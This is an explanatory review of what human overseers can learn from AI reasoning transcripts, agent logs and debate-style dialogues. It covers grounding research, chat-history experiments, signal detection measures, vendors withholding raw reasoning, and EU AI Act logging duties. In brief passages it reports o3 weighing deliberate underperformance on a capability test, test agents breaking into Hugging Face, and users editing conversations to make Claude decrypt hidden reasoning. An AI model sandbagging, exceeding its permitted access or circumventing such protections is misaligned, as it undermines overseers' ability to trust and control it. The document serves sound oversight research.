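# Reviewing AI reasoning transcripts and oversight dialogues: what human overseers can check

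## What overseers review and what makes a record reviewable

Human oversight of an AI system means that people assigned to the task monitor what the system does and step in when it creates a risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate and carried out by designated, trained people, and that it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Much of this work is reading. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, leave a record of each step. Researchers also stage debates between AI systems in front of a human judge. Overseers must decide whether an AI's output or conduct is acceptable, and these records are often their only view of what happened between the request and the result.

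In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from an unpublished paper by Viet Nguyen, a researcher at the University of Toronto, and his co-authors. The question was how to detect that the data reaching a certain type of prediction model have drifted away from what the model is suited to. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use and a supply of processors for experiments. It returned a finished paper, which Nguyen graded as he would a conference submission. He gave it 1 out of 6, a strong reject, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no usable signals exist there. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He knew that an AI had written the paper and he had his own answer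 to the question, so he was not a neutral referee, but any reader can check the flaw he named.

That verdict didn't require the record of the run, but the researchers needed the record to find out how six days of work had ended in such a paper. They found that the agent had dropped its initial hypotheses one after another as experiments failed, and had settled on its negative finding 40 hours earlier than planned. It then went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject", and stopped with 59% of its model budget unspent. The researchers also checked the raw model calls and the code for hidden or misrepresented results, which a reader of the finished paper could not have ruled out, and found no evidence of any.

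### Transcripts, logs and dialogues

An invented task shows how the main kinds of record differ. A company asks an agent how many customers cancelled in March, and the agent answers 131.

A reasoning transcript is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, kept so that someone can read it. Researchers also call it the model's chain of thought. Here it might run:

> The file has 412 cancellations, but 24 of them have no date. I can't assign those to a month, so I'll leave them out. I count 131 in March.

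The passage above is raw reasoning, the model's own working text. Some products display summarised reasoning, a shorter version written from the raw text. "Counted the March cancellations in the file" would be a fair summary of that passage, but it omits the 24 undated rows. Even the raw text may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which it does. Monitorability is a more practical measure of how well a human or machine reader can predict a property of the model's behaviour from the transcript.

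An agent log is the ordered record of one agent's run: its reasoning, its tool calls and what came back.

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Tool call | Open the cancellations file |
| 09:14:03 | Tool output | 412 rows, 24 with an empty date field |
| 09:14:09 | Reasoning | No month for those 24, so leave them out |
| 09:14:15 | Tool call | Count rows dated 1 to 31 March |
| 09:14:16 | Tool output | 131 |
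| 09:14:20 | Final answer | 131 customers cancelled in March |

The tool outputs make this different evidence from the transcript. The model did not write them, so a reader can check the model's account against them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record that arises from using an AI system, including the user's instructions and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes.

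A reviewer needs those instructions to tell whether the company told the agent to leave out the 24 incomplete rows or the agent chose to without saying so, which could make the answer wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group behind the research experiment, divides a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs, and warns that the inputs are hard to reconstruct. The task, the model provider and the scaffold (the software around the model that supplies its tools and prompts) may each contribute part of what the agent saw.

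An oversight dialogue is an exchange, such as a debate or a cross-examination, held so that a human can judge an AI's claim. In the invented case, one AI system might defend the figure of 131, and another might object that any of the undated cancellations could belong to March, so the true figure lies between 131 and 155. The defender might answer that the February report also left out undated rows. A manager who has never opened the file would then have to decide whether 131 is good enough. Both systems write their text for the manager and each argues a side, whereas the agent log was a by-product of doing the task.

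### Four jobs for a record

People use these records to notice that something is wrong, locate it, explain why it happened, and decide what to do. A record can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

Sometimes the result alone is enough to notice a problem, as it was for Nguyen. In other cases it isn't. An agent can fix a software bug by working out the cause or by copying the repair from the project's version history, and the tests pass either way. In the log-analysis paper, Kirgis and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 considered in its reasoning whether to underperform on a capability test, and then answered honestly. Its answer would look the same if it had never considered underperforming.

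Localisation means identifying the step at which an error occurs. In the invented log, that step is the entry at 09:14:09. It is easy to find among six rows, but agents' runs can extend to thousands of steps.

Explaining an agent's behavior takes more interpretation than the other jobs, and reviewers can disagree about it even when the record is complete. The researchers who studied Nguyen's agent had full logs of its run and agreed on what it had done and when, but they disagreed about whether its failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or locking on to an idea too early.

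An overseer's decision depends on much that no record contains. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess the risk against their goals, decide, intervene and then monitor again. Noticing, locating and explaining a problem all inform the decision, but someone who fully understands a log may still lack the authority to stop the agent, or have no intervention that would help. Overseers can also decide before they have an explanation. Nguyen could reject the paper without knowing how it came about, though anyone hoping to repair the agent would need to know. The characteristic mistake at this stage is overreliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

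### What a medium allows

The terms for describing what readers can do with a record come from the psychology of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. What a speaker says becomes part of common ground only once the listener gives some evidence of having understood it, such as nodding, answering appropriately or continuing to pay attention. Clark and Brennan called this process grounding, and it continues until both people believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

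How much effort grounding takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan listed eight "constraints", a slightly misleading word, since most of them are things a medium makes possible. Copresence means that the parties share a physical environment. Visibility means that they can see each other, and audibility that they communicate by speaking. With cotemporality, a message arrives at roughly the moment of its production; with simultaneity, both parties can send and receive at once. The other three bear most directly on written records:

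- Sequentiality: the parties' turns cannot get out of order. Conversation has this property. Email does not, because any number of unrelated messages can come between a message and its reply.
- Reviewability: the receiver can go back over the sender's messages. Speech fades, but a letter or a recording stays behind for either partner, "or even by a third party", to review later.
- Revisability: the sender can change a message privately before the receiver gets it.

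Of the properties Clark and Brennan list, face-to-face conversation has all except reviewability and revisability, and email has only those two. The reader of an email can reread it, but has to work out what it responds to and imagine the setting in which someone wrote it, whereas a listener in the room already knows. An overseer who opens an agent log a week after the run has the same difficulty, usually to a greater degree.

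The comparison is limited because Clark and Brennan described two people who both want the message to get across. An agent's log entry mostly serves the agent's own next step, and nobody waits for a sign that the overseer has understood it. The overseer is a third party, whom their definition of reviewability mentions only in passing. Revisability, which helps correspondents write clearer letters, can be a problem in a record of conduct, because a private revision can remove what an overseer needs to see. Their account therefore offers distinctions and hypotheses about AI records, but not evidence about them. It fits best where a judge in an oversight dialogue can ask questions and get answers.

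By the late 1990s researchers were using the word "persistence" for the trace that typed conversation leaves behind. *Persistence Matters*, a 2004 conference paper by Gergle, Millen and colleagues, measured persistence as the amount of dialogue history a chat window displays. It compared pairs of people who could see about one turn with pairs who could see about six. The researchers reasoned that visible history shows both parties what they already share. For example, someone directing a jigsaw puzzle can type "the blue one" and expect to be understood if the message about the blue piece is still on the screen.

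AI records need wider definitions of persistence, reviewability and sequencing, because an overseer's screen may show only the last twenty lines of a log that is stored intact on a server. Persistence is whether the record still exists, complete and unaltered, when someone wants to read it. Reviewability is whether a reader can return to an earlier part of the record, find what matters and understand it. This is stricter than Clark and Brennan's definition, which counts a letter as reviewable because it stays behind and would therefore also count a 100,000-line log with no search function. Sequencing covers both the order of entries in the record and the order in which an overseer sees them, which differ when someone reads the final answer first. If several subagents worked at once, the order of entries may itself be a matter of choice.

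### Flagging more and judging better

Testing whether a better record helps requires measuring how well reviewers use it, and the number of runs they flag as faulty is a misleading measure. If reviewers flag twice as many runs with a new log viewer, they may have become better at spotting faults, or just more willing to flag runs.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgments on noisy evidence, separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. The hit rate is the share of faulty records that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound records that the reader flags. Both rates depend on the decision criterion, which is how suspicious a record must seem before the reader flags it. The counts below are invented and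 assume 100 faulty and 100 sound logs, so each count is also a percentage.

| Reader | Faulty logs flagged | Sound logs flagged | All flags | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, high criterion | 50 | 7 | 57 | 1.5 |
| Reader A, lower criterion | 77 | 23 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Reader B | 77 | 7 | 84 | 2.2 |

The last column measures discriminability, the ability to tell faulty logs from sound ones. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. It assumes that the levels of suspicion aroused by faulty and sound logs follow two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres. When Reader A lowers the criterion, the hit rate rises from 50% to 77%, but the false-alarm rate more than triples and d′ does not change. Reader B flags fewer logs than Reader A does at the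 lower criterion, but is better at telling faulty logs from sound ones.

Percentage correct does not solve the problem, because Reader A's score rises from about 72% to 77% when only the criterion changes. *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article (Wixted, 2026), gives a contrasting example in which two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%; the other has 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. Percentage correct is even less useful in an experiment that includes only faulty records, since a reader who flags everything scores 100%.

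The right criterion depends on how serious a miss is and how common faults are. If 10 of 1,000 logs are faulty, Reader A catches about 8 of them at the lower criterion and also flags about 228 sound logs. At the high criterion, Reader A catches about 5 and flags about 69 sound logs. Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts who look for rare, serious acts, such as a coding agent deleting a database, to worry mainly about misses, since they can check the few alarms by hand. That works when the sign is as plain as a deletion command, but a vaguer fault, such as an unjustified assumption, may produce many alarms.

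### Evidence and access to it

A low hit rate can occur because the record lacks the evidence or because the reader fails to find or use it. Asking whether richer logs improve oversight conflates these two causes. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in listing what monitoring requires: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer then has to detect it and interpret it correctly.

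The summarised reasoning in the cancellations example fails on evidence, because it never mentions the undated rows and even a skilled, patient reviewer could not recover them from it. Dubois and colleagues describe a failure of access. They were examining logs of agents working on computer-security challenges, where scores were unexpectedly low, and found by reading a sample by hand that some agents had declined to carry out key steps. They then built a scanner, an automated search for patterns in logs, to look for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". It found a few cases but missed others because the models had refused in varied language. The missed refusals were already in the logs, so recording more would not have helped the scanner find them.

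Reviewers can miss a problem because the record lacks the evidence or because they never reach it in the record. Fixing one of these failures can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Keeping every tool output adds evidence but gives reviewers more to read, while a summary is quicker to read but may omit evidence they need. If reviewers in an experiment get fuller logs and don't detect more problems, that result alone cannot show whether the added material lacked the evidence or the reviewers never got to it.

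## What text-chat experiments show about keeping the dialogue

In the early 2000s, designers of chat programs had to decide how much of a conversation to keep on the screen, and some preferred to use the limited space for other things. Apple's iChat gave part of the window to pictures of the participants. Chat Circles, a research program by Viegas and Donath, showed only each person's latest message and let it fade, in imitation of speech. Gergle and colleagues suspected that showing less history caused problems, and they used the theory of grounding to predict for whom and when. Their experiment is useful for thinking about oversight because it changed how much of the conversation people could see while keeping the task the same.

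### How visible history helps two people

Suppose one person, the helper, has a picture of a finished jigsaw and types instructions to another, the worker, who has the pieces. Keeping their recent messages on screen can help them in three ways.

Keeping the dialogue on screen spares workers' memory. A worker who reads where a piece goes and then stops to ask about its colour can forget the position by the time the answer comes. If the instruction is still visible, the worker can glance back at it. One worker in the experiment, who had almost no history on the screen, settled with the helper whether part of a piece was purple or brown and then typed "alright, where's it go again?" The helper had to repeat the position.

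Keeping the dialogue on screen also lets the helper use shorter phrases, such as "the blue one". Once the message about the blue piece has left the screen, the helper has to guess what the worker remembers, and memory for such things seems to be short. Clark and Sengul (1979), in *In search of referents for nouns and pronouns*, timed how quickly people understood sentences containing phrases like this. People were quicker when the thing referred to had come up one sentence earlier rather than two or three, and follow-up experiments suggested that the last clause mattered most. A reader can look further back than that on a screen, which may be part of the reason participants in the online business seminars that O'Neill and Martin studied in *Text Chat In Action* (2003) kept several interleaved threads going with little confusion.

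Finally, because typing is slow, a helper can save time by describing the next piece while the worker is still placing the last one. The messages stay on the screen until the worker is ready for them. But if the window holds only one turn, a new message replaces the instruction that the worker is following, so helpers with so little space typically waited until the worker had read and acted on each message.

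### The jigsaw experiment

Gergle and colleagues recruited 16 pairs of professionals and students from the area around Cambridge, Massachusetts, all of them practised typists and chat users. In each pair, the worker had to arrange four of eight pieces to match a target that only the helper could see. The instructions were to finish as quickly as possible.

The experiment varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The chat window showed either 12 lines (about six turns) or two lines (about one turn). The puzzle pieces were either easily named plain colours or plaids, which are hard to name. The helper saw either a live view of the worker's puzzle or a black rectangle in its place. Eight pairs had the live view and eight did not. Every pair used both window sizes and both kinds of piece, and solved four puzzles in each combination.

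Pairs took an average of 136.5 seconds per puzzle with the longer history and 152.8 seconds with the shorter one. The researchers called this reduction of about 11% small but reliable. These averages leave out a lot of detail, as the completion times in seconds show.

| Puzzles | One turn visible | Six turns visible |
|---|---|---|
| All | 152.8 | 136.5 |
| Plain pieces | 103.7 | 105.7 |
| Plaid pieces | 201.8 | 167.3 |
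| Helper could see the work | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| Helper could not see the work | 214.5 | 179.4 |

The chat history saved about 35 seconds when the pieces were hard to describe, but made no measurable difference when they were easy to describe. A helper who wants an easy piece, such as the red one, can put everything the worker needs into one short message, so neither has a reason to look back. The history also saved about 35 seconds when the helper could not see the puzzle, but made no measurable difference when the helper could. These results do not establish that history helps only when both difficulties are present, because the test for that three-way interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

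With six turns visible, the pairs also sent more messages per puzzle than with one (16 against 13.6), but the messages were slightly shorter (5.7 words against 6.5), so the total number of words was about the same. Helpers described a piece over several messages and stopped once the worker had guessed it. With one turn visible, they put more into each message, presumably because they could not count on the previous one still being visible. This made up for some of what they lost by seeing less of the dialogue.

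### Seeing the work

The live view of the puzzle saved far more time than the chat history. Pairs with the live view finished in 92.3 seconds on average, and pairs without it took 197.0. The difference of about 105 seconds is more than six times the 16 seconds that the history saved. Because the comparison is between two groups of eight pairs, differences between the people could explain some of the gap, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

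Pairs in which the helper could see the puzzle also used fewer than half as many words, 51.8 per puzzle against 121.4. The helper could see a piece arrive and move on to the next instruction without waiting for the worker to report it. One helper was typing a further detail when the correct piece appeared, so the helper deleted the sentence and typed a confirmation instead. When the helper could not see the puzzle, the worker had to announce each step ("ok ,got it") and the helper had to trust that the announcement was correct.

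Gergle and colleagues had predicted that the view would matter more than the chat history, for a reason that also applies well beyond jigsaws. A chat history contains only what both people have already read, so the helper can use it to recall something forgotten but not to learn anything new. The view of the puzzle supplies information that the helper would otherwise get only if the worker typed it. In the terms used earlier for overseers, the history improved access to evidence, while the view added evidence. The history stopped helping once the view was available because a helper who can see where the pieces are has little need to reread messages about where they should be.

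An overseer faces a similar choice between reading an agent's account of its work and looking at the work. In the invented example of the customer cancellations, the manager could reread the agent's reasoning, or could open the file and see 24 rows without a date. The jigsaw result gives some reason to expect that opening the file would help more. But the helper could spot a wrong piece by comparing it with the target picture, and many overseers have no equivalent. Someone who inspects a 60-page analysis or a large change to a codebase often has no correct version to compare it with, and then seeing the work directly may help much less.

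### A longer history that made no difference

An earlier experiment found no such benefit. McCarthy and Monk (1994), in *Measuring the quality of computer-mediated communication*, compared three configurations of a text conferencing system and found no significant differences in task outcome. According to Gergle and colleagues, the pairs in that work had to redesign a banking hall, and their text windows held either 6 or 30 lines of up to ten words each. Pairs with 30 lines referred to messages further back in the discussion, but their results were no better.

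Gergle and colleagues suggest that the banking-hall task may not have been sensitive enough. That is plausible, because a jigsaw has one solution and timing can detect small gains, whereas a banking hall presumably has many acceptable layouts, so a smoother conversation need not produce a measurably better one. Another possible explanation is that the first few turns of history provide most of the benefit and further lines add little. Even the shorter window in the banking-hall study held six lines, compared with two in the jigsaw study's shorter window. The tasks and measures differed too much to tell which explanation is right.

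McCarthy and Monk's participants used the longer history, so counting only how often they looked back would have made it seem a success. An evaluation of a log viewer could be misleading in the same way, because overseers may scroll further and cite more entries but still reach the same verdicts.

### Readers who were never in the conversation

Unlike the helper and the worker, who could question each other, an overseer who opens a transcript the following week can't question the participants. Psychologists have studied people in much the same position. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes the psychologist Herbert Clark's scheme for the roles in a conversation. Besides speakers and addressees, the scheme includes side-participants, who belong to the conversation but aren't speaking or being spoken to at that moment, and overhearers, who look on without any rights or responsibilities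 in it. Overhearers are bystanders if the speakers know they are present, and eavesdroppers if they listen secretly or at a later time. By that definition, most people who review logs are eavesdroppers, even when their employer is open about the review.

The role matters because of how people settle what their words refer to. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had pairs talk about arranging complex figures. In their account, a speaker offers a description, and the addressee either accepts it or works with the speaker to repair, expand or replace it until both accept a version. They try to minimize their joint effort, so they stop as soon as the addressee understands well enough. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, add that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, who rely on this when they interpret it. An outsider may therefore need more explanation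 than the participants had reason to give.

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark tested whether outsiders can follow a conversation as well as the person being addressed. In a matching game, one partner described abstract figures so that the other could identify them, while overhearers tried to follow the same descriptions. The addressees were more accurate. Overhearers who heard the whole game did better than those who came in at the third round, by which time the partners had agreed on names for the figures. Schober and Clark concluded that addressees understand better because they help to build the understanding, while overhearers can only take in the result.

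Those overhearers were listening to speech. A written record might remove their handicap, because a reader can slow down and go back. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues came close to testing this in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), using transcripts of matching games that groups of two to six people had played by text chat. Each game had six rounds and used the same 12 abstract images. The researchers showed the chat to people who had not taken part and asked them which image the group was discussing. These readers had to pick exactly one image, so they could not do better just by being more willing to raise an alarm, as readers who flag faulty logs can.

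In one experiment, 60 readers saw single exchanges out of context and identified the correct image 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing. Outsiders can evidently get a lot from a transcript, although the original players did better. Readers had the most trouble with descriptions that were unlike those of other groups. Some images were much easier to identify than others, and this affected accuracy more than differences between readers did.

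For a further experiment, the researchers chose ten games in which the players had developed strong private shorthand. Each of 196 readers worked through a complete game, about half with the exchanges in their original order and the rest with them shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, and having been a player multiplied them by a further 4.4 or so. If a reader of the shuffled version had a 50% chance of being right, a reader of the ordered version would have about 69%, and a player about 91%. The benefit of reading in order shrank somewhat in later rounds, but the researchers found no such decline in the benefit of having played.

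The players' advantage may not come entirely from taking part, because, as Boyce and colleagues caution, players and readers may have differed in effort and in the time they spent. Still, these readers had the complete text of the descriptions, in order, and revealed words stayed visible until they chose an image, so a better record of the text could have added very little. But they could not ask what a nickname meant, and no one had written the descriptions for them. When describers in such games get a new partner, they go back to longer descriptions, which suggests that people know a newcomer won't understand their shorthand. An agent that writes notes for its own next step has no new partner to prompt it to write more fully.

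Readers may also fail to notice that they have missed something. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, Italian speakers and Mandarin speakers listened to Spanish and to Northern Jiangsu Chinese and judged how well they had understood what the speaker meant. Both groups overestimated their understanding more with the language closer to their own. The study did not test AI reasoning transcripts, so it is a guess that the effect extends to them. But these transcripts often use ordinary English words in unfamiliar ways, and an overseer who recognises every word could easily feel more certain of the meaning than they should.

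Outsiders also have an advantage. Bly reported in 1993 that overhearers can detect evasive language that addressees miss, apparently because addressees are busy helping the speaker make sense. An overseer reading a transcript may therefore catch evasions that a participant would miss. But participants can influence outsiders. In the experiments reported in *Addressee Backchannels Can Bias Third-Party Memory and Judgment*, observers watched one person give another personal information that could seem good or bad. The listener reacted warmly or coolly, and under some conditions that reaction biased what the observers later remembered. An overseer who reads one AI system's approving comments on another's work could be open to the same bias.

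### From chat windows to AI records

The jigsaw pairs got three benefits from visible history, and the help to memory carries over best to AI oversight. A reader who can see step 12 while judging step 40 does not have to remember it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The freedom to refer back carries over in part. An agent's later entries may depend on earlier ones, and a reader who has the earlier ones can work out what the later ones refer to. But nobody checks that the reader has done so unless the overseer can ask questions, as some judges in debates can. The overlap of writing and acting carries over only to live supervision, where an overseer watches an agent work, can interrupt it, and so has the role most like the helper's.

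Scale is a more serious obstacle. The longer history in the jigsaw experiment was 12 lines, and a pair needed fewer than 90 words to finish a puzzle. Everything worth looking back at fitted on the screen, so no one had to search for it. Gergle and colleagues thought that a longer history might help their pairs even more, but they tested only two lengths. Even the 30 lines in the banking-hall study amount to 300 words at most, while an agent log can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. These experiments don't show what happens when people have to search the record, or when reading it takes longer than doing the task.

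Another problem is that the researchers relied on speed, because the pairs solved almost all the puzzles correctly and errors were a less useful measure. The 35 seconds saved on plaid pieces can't be used to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. With a better record, overseers might work faster but catch the same number of faults. Boyce and colleagues measured how accurately people worked out what a speaker meant, but an overseer can understand that an agent left out 24 rows and still fail to see that this was a mistake.

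All of these participants had honest partners who wanted them to find the right piece or image. An AI system's text may be incomplete or misleading, even if nothing in the system resembles an intention to deceive, and showing an overseer more misleading text could make them more confident in a wrong conclusion. The one piece of evidence about less open speakers comes from Clark and Schaefer, who asked pairs in 1987 to hide their meaning from an overhearer. Boyce and colleagues report that overhearers could often still work out what the pair was referring to. But those overhearers had to identify something the speakers really were discussing, while an overseer may first have to find out whether the record has left anything out.

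## What AI systems record, who can see it and how long it lasts

Suppose the company with the cancellations file uses an agent built on a commercial model to compile the report every month. Seven months after the March report, an auditor asks why it left out 24 rows. By then, the evidence has passed through the model provider's servers, the scaffold that runs the agent and the company's archive. Each may have dropped something the auditor needs, either because of a policy or because nobody thought to keep it.

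### From the model to the archive

Raw reasoning is usually the first part of the record to be lost. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that it can't assign undated rows to a month, but the provider doesn't send that text to the company using the model. According to Anthropic's customer guide, *Thinking*, the newest Claude models by default return an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the company can't read. The company can request a summary, which a different model writes. But that setting applies only to requests sent with it turned on, so turning it on in October won't produce summaries of reasoning from March.

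The company still pays for the reasoning it cannot read, so the bill shows how long that reasoning was. In a sample response in Google's *Gemini thinking*, 297 of 530 tokens were reasoning. OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that a model can use up its token allowance before it starts to answer, in which case the customer may pay for the reasoning and see no response.

The model can also lose access to its own earlier reasoning. When the manager sends a follow-up request, the software assembles a new input from the conversation so far, and it may leave that reasoning out. This is the default for OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 and for many older Claude models. Newer models generally keep the reasoning, although switching to a different model partway through can still remove it. If the manager then asks why the March figure omits 24 rows, a model without its earlier reasoning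 can only infer the reason from the rest of the conversation. Its answer may be right, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the gap could mistake this inference for a memory of its original reasoning. OpenAI's interface can report which reasoning it removed and why. If a developer switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, Anthropic's interface "silently disables thinking" for that request, and the developer has to notice that the reasoning blocks are missing.

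Long runs eventually exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The software running the agent then compacts the conversation by replacing older turns with a summary. The original turns survive if the software archives them first, but if it saves only the current state of the conversation, the summary overwrites them. An auditor needs the originals to see what happened and the summary to see what the agent was working from afterwards.

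Scaffolds may also truncate bulky tool outputs. Suppose the scaffold passed only the first 200 of the 412 rows to the model. If the log holds the full output, a reviewer will blame the model for ignoring rows it never received. If the log holds only the shortened version, the reviewer can't tell what was in the rest. Even text that looks like clutter can matter. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that these messages had revealed to the model that it was being evaluated.

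Timestamps take up almost no space, but without them the auditor can't match the agent's log against the database's log to find out whether someone corrected the file before or after the agent read it. Recorded settings can be misleading. OpenAI lets developers change a model's reasoning effort partway through a conversation, but each response still lists the level set in the original request, so a reviewer who trusted that field could describe the run wrongly.

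Archived logs may then be cleaned. Dubois and colleagues treat removing incomplete runs as part of preparing logs for analysis, and doing so left 1,247 transcripts in their own collection. This makes sense for comparing models, because incomplete runs distort the scores, but it is risky after an incident, since a run that crashed or that someone stopped may be the one reviewers need to examine.

Finally, the record may be deleted before anyone reviews it. Customers can delete a stored response with a command listed in OpenAI's reference pages. They can also tell OpenAI not to store responses, in which case they have to keep the conversation themselves. If a company clears its logs every 90 days, an auditor who arrives seven months after a conversation will find no record of it in those logs, however good the original record was.

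### What developers show, and to whom

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold raw reasoning from customers who use their models through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the model writes its reasoning and its answer to separate channels, and that whoever runs the model can read all of the reasoning. The table is current as of November 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic, and June 2026 for Google.

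| Model | Reasoning shown by default | Available on request | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | None | Summary | Withheld |
| Anthropic's newest Claude models | None | Summary; on some models, progress notes alone | Withheld |
| Google's Gemini models | None | Summary, sometimes empty | Withheld |
| gpt-oss | Whatever the operator chooses | Whatever the operator chooses | Available to the operator |

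In under two years, Anthropic has reduced how much of Claude's reasoning customers can see. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, and since Claude Opus 4.7 customers have had to request even those. Several recent Claude models may also refuse if asked to write out their reasoning in the answer.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Customers can't check this because they don't see the original, and the summarising model may have no information indicating that the 24 undated rows matter to an auditor. Some Claude models also write progress notes between tool calls, addressed to the person watching the agent. When a customer asks for summaries, these notes come back in the same form as summarised reasoning, so a reviewer can't tell which passages the model wrote for an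 audience.

People who use a finished product see whatever its maker passes on, and the labels can be confusing. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says users can view "the full thinking process" in Agent Studio, Google's tool for building and testing agents, but later says that the panel showing this process contains a summary.

The developers' own staff are better placed to see the raw text, since the company's servers produce it and can decrypt the copies that customers send back. Customer guides don't cover which employees may read it or how long the company keeps it. Staff who have access may still not look in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's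 realisation that its own models were responsible.

Outside evaluators have to negotiate what they can see. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, obtained models and extensive non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a May 2026 report on risks from their internal agents. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked for more access. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts or the means to reconstruct incidents, and to be able to interview staff, search the training data and run the models themselves. A transcript covers only what happened, so investigators would run the models to find out whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

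Getting the archive from a customer is a poor substitute because, on several recent Claude models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. An evaluator could read the visible text of a run but could not resume the run from an unlinked account with the reasoning intact.

### Why developers withhold raw reasoning

The main stated reason is to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to API customers, describes unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. Reasoning is especially valuable for distillation, and Anthropic argues that a copycat model could gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. Encrypting the reasoning did not fully protect it, because a user could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print it.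 For many accounts, the API now rejects a request if the text before a reasoning block has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the block. OpenAI also cites distillation as a reason for removing reasoning after certain changes to a conversation.

Anthropic also says that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption protects if someone leaks a transcript. OpenAI gave other reasons for withholding the reasoning when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Google recommends reading the summaries to understand failures, and gives no reason for withholding the full reasoning.

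These are decent reasons not to send raw reasoning to every account holder, but much weaker reasons to refuse a vetted investigator who wants to read a few hundred runs under a confidentiality agreement. A developer can check who an auditor is, while it can't easily tell an honest customer from a fake account. Operators of gpt-oss face a different problem. They have access to all of the reasoning, but OpenAI instructs them to drop it from the model's input in the turn after a final answer, so they need to save a copy if they want to read it later.

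### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

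Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

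These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act does not settle whether "events" include reasoning text, because Article 12 neither defines the word nor mentions reasoning. A regulator could argue that a passage in which an agent decides to ignore some of its data is relevant to identifying a risk, and therefore belongs in the log. On a narrower reading, an event is something like receiving an input or returning a result. The list for biometric systems fits this reading better, since it includes no internal processing. Even the broader reading would not help much with a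 hosted model, because a deployer can't keep readable reasoning that it never received. An employer could hold six months of inputs, outputs and encrypted blocks, and its overseers would still have no reasoning to read when they asked why the system ranked one applicant below another.

### Choosing records for the person who will review them

Overseers can do a good deal without the model's reasoning if someone has kept the right records of the rest of the process. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops this idea from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts generally ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the official reached the right outcome. For example, they check whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Officials have no general duty to give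 reasons, so judges are used to reviewing decisions without them.

A reviewer of an automated decision can likewise examine who chose the data, what the model received and produced, and what people did with the output. In the cancellations case, the company's instructions, the file as it stood in April and the agent's database query would show how 24 customers were left out of the count.

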